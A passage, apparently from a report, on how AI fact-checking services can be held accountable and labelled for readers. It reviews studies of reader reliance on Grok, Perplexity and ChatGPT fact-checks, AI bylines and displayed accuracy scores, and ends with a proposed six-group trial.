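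A submission limit penalizes carelessness in people who would otherwise submit more, because a careless paper takes a place that a better one could have had. It doesn't affect someone who writes one bad paper a month. The limit also applies only to the submitter, not to every author, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month this way. STOC avoids this by letting each person appear as an author on no more than five submissions.

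Avasthi objects that arXiv's submission cap depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. A careful researcher with good tools hits the same limit as someone posting AI-written filler. Community Notes handles this better, since an AI writer's quota there grows with its hit rate. On arXiv, a paper that turns out to be wrong a year later does not reduce its submitter's quota, so the cap protects moderators but gives authors little reason to be right.

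### Who pays, and how soon

| Who bears the loss | How soon | What is likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model, in training | Before readers see a verdict | Its stated confidence, on questions like those in the training |
| The operator, after a customer sues | 15 months after the booking in Moffatt's case | Answers that customers act on and can prove they lost money by |
| The operator, after the subject sues | Keene's case is unresolved 17 months after the first alleged falsehood | Answers about people who complain, and perhaps about anyone with a name |
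| The reader, under a disclaimer | Immediately | Very little, unless the warning is specific |
| The insurer, then the operator through its premium | At the next renewal | Whatever the insurer measures |
| The signatory | About three months at Deloitte | Whatever the signatory has time to check |

The restaurant would do best if the operator were liable and had insurance. Nobody would pay anything over the picture of the Ryanair window, because no reader lost money and the verdict didn't defame anyone. The bond that protects readers from bribery wouldn't help either, since an honest mistake is not misconduct.

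An operator that wanted a stake in such verdicts would have to create one. Example Checks could offer £50 to the first person to prove any given verdict wrong, and its outside experts could decide disputes. If 5% of its 12,000 verdicts were wrong and people found every error, this would cost £30,000 a year, and halving the error rate would save £15,000. The reward would also give strangers a reason to look for mistakes.

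If the service paid for every error, some people would send in trick claims that they knew it would get wrong, then collect the money. To prevent this, the service could choose 500 old verdicts at random each month and pay only for errors in those. A trick claim planted among the year's 12,000 verdicts would then have about a 4% chance of being chosen each month.

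## Checking whether readers use names and records well

Names, scores and penalties are wasted if readers ignore them or focus on the wrong things. Attribution works if readers rely more on sources that are more often right.

Over-reliance means accepting a verdict that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Reducing one often increases the other. In an experiment with visual puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared ways of presenting an AI's answers. People who saw explanations written by a language model accepted 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. People who saw the AI's probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. These differences could be due to chance, but they show the trade-off. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and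 people accept a share *g* of its right answers and recover from a share *r* of its wrong ones, then

final accuracy = *ag* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

At these rates, if an AI was right 90% of the time, people would be right 77% of the time with explanations and 72% with probabilities. If the AI was right only 60% of the time, they would be right 57% of the time with explanations and 60% with probabilities. Making readers more sceptical therefore improves their accuracy when a service is poor but reduces it when the service is good. A service should judge its labels by how often readers end up right, not just by readers' trust or the number of errors they catch.

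### Asking Grok and Perplexity

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. The researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 of the posts with those of human fact-checkers.

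| Who is compared | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |
| Grok and Perplexity, on all posts that both rated | 52.6% |

Both bots did significantly worse than the humans, though the humans were a low standard because they disagreed more than a third of the time. On 13.6% of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong.

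The API versions of Grok that the researchers tested agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The bot that people were using did worse, so testing only the API would have made the bot look better than it was. OpenAI and Google had made the opposite complaint about Full Fact's API tests, saying they made the companies' products look worse than they were.

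The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. For comparison, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study of more than 14,000 people in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false information by nearly 28%.

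When the researchers revealed which model had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. The two bots agreed with human fact-checkers about equally often, so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't justify the split. At least one party was probably trusting Grok too much or too little because of its name.

Names also affect which AI people ask. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Most people have little experience to base this choice on. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 76.8% of the users in a sample of 169,137 requests had asked Grok only once. The true share must be lower, because the sample misses some requests. But even someone who asks ten times will rarely find out how many of the answers were right.

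Grok's name isn't even a reliable guide to its politics. *AI’s Political Architecture* describes research in which Americans judged the answers of the major models available in late summer 2025 and rated Grok's the most left-wing. A year later, Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked chatbots to choose candidates in nearly 500 American elections, and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests much of the leaning came from what it found online. The tasks in the two studies differed, and the model had probably changed in between, but a reader who knows only the name can't allow for either.

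### Changing only the reputation

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when a model gets a bad reputation but is otherwise unchanged. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the view with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' position.

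Beforehand, some participants read a short warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources. Others read this and also saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning, 0.93 among those who read the short warning and 0.86 among those who also saw the picture. The warning with the picture therefore made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, with a 95% range of 16% to 40%. People who saw it also wrote and argued more. If the economists are right, the warning caused under-reliance, and a rival could cause it with as little effort.

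The longer warning also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots in general, much as a retraction reduces citations of related papers.

A fact-checker's political slant seems to matter less when it doesn't come with a famous name. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking bots from the same OpenAI model. One had left-wing instructions and could search only left-leaning news sites, and the other was its right-wing equivalent. Participants saw examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian or Fox News, but weren't told the bots' political leanings. Both bots changed people's trust in headlines, whatever the reader's politics. A bot politically distant from the reader was less effective only when it confirmed a true headline that was also politically distant.

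This appears to conflict with the split over Grok. People may have been reacting to what they already thought of Grok or its owner, Elon Musk, whereas they had no prior opinion of an unknown bot. Another possible explanation is that participants had to question the bots before rating a headline again, so they could consider the bots' answers as well as the label.

When He and colleagues let people choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-wing one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. The left-wing bot classified about 88% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the study and whether the headline was true, and the right-wing bot about 80% to 91%. Some conservatives therefore gave up a little accuracy to get a bot they liked.

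### What an AI byline does

Readers can distrust work simply because it is labelled "AI". Studies reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that people thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not AI had written them. In another study, readers trusted articles with an AI label less even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Such a label fails the test because it lowers trust in good and bad work alike. Listing the articles' sources reduced the loss of trust.

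An AI byline may help when the alternative is a source that readers already distrust. *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025) reports an experiment in which Republicans saw imitation social media posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump. Some posts had labels from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes. On average, labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. The AI labels worked best, while those from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. The experiment tested only Republicans, so a service that credited its verdicts to "AI" because of this result might lose as many Democrats as it gained Republicans.

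### When the verdict is wrong

An early experiment suggested that AI fact-checks can make readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. The fact-checks correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. But they labelled only three of the true ones as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain.

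The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Human fact-checks raised it by about 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The harm was clearer in particular cases. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by nearly 13 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.

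The comparison with humans doesn't show what the byline did, because participants saw different fact-checks as well as different labels. The model is also long out of date. He and colleagues' bots were right far more often, but readers still followed them when they were wrong. These are the average changes in trust, on a five-point scale, in the study where people used both bots:

| | Bot was right | Bot was wrong |
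|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False headlines | −0.78 | +0.45 |

When the bot called a true headline false, it did as much harm as a correct verdict did good. Participants could read the bot's reasons, check its sources and ask as many questions as they liked, but this did not protect them. The wrong verdicts may have been on harder headlines, which participants knew less about.

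Readers also have trouble interpreting a bot's uncertainty. ChatGPT's uncertainty made people more likely to believe false headlines. An "unverifiable" verdict from He and colleagues' bots lowered trust in false headlines, but it lowered trust in true headlines in one study and raised it in the other. Example Checks declines a fifth of the claims it receives, so it should explain what declining a claim means. It could say, for example, that 40% of the claims it declined last year turned out to be true.

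### What a displayed score does

A score can show accuracy alone, while a name carries a whole reputation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of showing people an AI's accuracy score. Their 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. The participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI guessed correctly on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, and only half of the participants knew the figure.

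| AI's accuracy | Switched, figure hidden | Switched, figure shown | Final accuracy, figure hidden | Final accuracy, figure shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

People relied on all three AIs about equally when the figure was hidden, because they expected any AI to be right about 60% of the time. They relied more on the better ones when it was shown, which is the effect attribution is supposed to have, even though no names were given.

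The gains in accuracy were less impressive. The worst AI lowered people's accuracy by five percentage points from their first guesses when they didn't know how accurate it was, but didn't lower it when they did. Both groups still ended up about equally accurate, because the people who were told the AI's accuracy happened to make worse first guesses. Even after learning that the AI was right only 20% of the time, people switched to its guess on 14% of the transcripts, although a random guess would have been right 33% of the time.

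Showing the score did not reduce under-reliance. Anyone who always followed the best AI would have been right 60% of the time, but people were right only 46% to 48% of the time. They were about 60% confident in their own guesses, though only 37% of those guesses were right, so an AI with 60% accuracy didn't seem worth following. A service could address this by printing readers' typical accuracy beside its own, such as "Readers get 37% of these right by themselves, and we get 60%."

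The displayed figure was also more informative than a real track record, because it covered the same five transcripts that people were judging. A real record covers past verdicts, and the next transcripts may be harder to judge.

In another experiment, *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people charts of past performance didn't improve their reliance, meaning whether they followed an AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. An overall score can't help much with telling right verdicts from wrong ones, because it is the same for every verdict. It can help a reader choose between two services, but to find the bad verdicts from one service, readers need something that varies with the verdict, such as the evidence or the stated confidence. Showing the AI's confidence did seem to help in this experiment. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, lists showing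 uncertainty among the methods that have had no effect, along with two kinds of explanation.

### Brand, score or evidence

A service has to decide what to put beside each verdict. It could show its brand, its score on the topic, or only the evidence.

The brand lets a reader complain, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers to 89% of questions about voting in American elections, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. The figure was 66% for Grok 4.3, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Voters would benefit from knowing about such large differences, but few people could have guessed them from the names. Someone who avoided Grok for political reasons and chose Sonnet would not have got better answers.

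A score by topic gives readers this information directly. But somebody has to keep it up to date, because a new configuration can make last month's figure wrong. A reader may also mistake a score of 89% on voting rules for a general grade and trust the service just as much about photographs. The score should therefore appear only on verdicts about its topic.

Showing only the evidence leaves the judgement to the reader and makes a brand's reputation less likely to influence it. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looked for sources to check what a language model had told them. But a list of sources helps only if readers can tell which are good. NewsGuard audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan, according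 to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it benefits from such findings, though anyone can check who runs a site.

The choice of sources can also persuade readers for the wrong reasons. *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment with 682 Americans. When a false story favoured the reader's own party, an AI verdict against it worked better if it cited a source from the reader's side. An honest service could use this to reach people who would otherwise ignore it, but a service that picks its citations to suit each reader may be just as persuasive when it is wrong. Showing everyone the same sources would be safer, with one from each side where both have reported the facts.

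### A trial with six groups

None of these experiments compares a real brand, a score by topic and the evidence alone on the same claims. Example Checks could run such an experiment with a less accurate service. Each reader would judge 20 claims as true or false, 10 with help from each service. The groups would differ only in what appeared beside each claim.

| Group | Verdict | Brand | Score on the topic | Evidence |
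|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | | | | |
| Unsigned verdict | ✓ | | | |
| Brand | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Score | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Brand and score | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Evidence only | | | | ✓ |

Comparing "Brand" with "Unsigned verdict" would show the effect of a name alone, and comparing "Score" with "Unsigned verdict" would show the effect of a record alone. The "Brand and score" group would show whether a good record can overcome a name that readers dislike. For this test, the second service should be famous, since few people have strong feelings about Example Checks.

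The claims should be a random sample of about 200 that readers sent in, and the verdicts should be those the services actually gave. If the organisers added errors to make the results clearer, the displayed scores would be false, and careful readers would learn to distrust them. Readers should earn a bonus for right answers, as they did in the game-show experiment, to give them a reason to think.

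The main result would be the share of final judgements that were right. Each group would need about 3,550 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 73%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, which might double that to about 7,000, or 350 readers per group. At $4 a reader, the rate that He and colleagues paid, six groups would cost about $8,400. Detecting a three-point difference between a brand's effects on Democrats and Republicans would take roughly four times as many people.

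The organisers would also want to know why readers went wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares each person with a hypothetical one who follows the AI equally often, but on the cases where it is most likely to help. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time, the hypothetical person would be right 76% of the time, and the best possible use of the AI would give 80%. Readers have lost six points by choosing the wrong verdicts to follow and four by following too many or too few. A score might recover the four points, but readers would need better evidence to recover the other six.

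The trial could also ask about trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), asking people to report their trust in an AI barely changed how they used it. Over-reliance was 34.8% among those asked and 37.2% among those not asked. If the brand raised trust but lowered accuracy, Example Checks should remove the brand from the verdict but keep it in the signed record, where anyone with a complaint could still find it.
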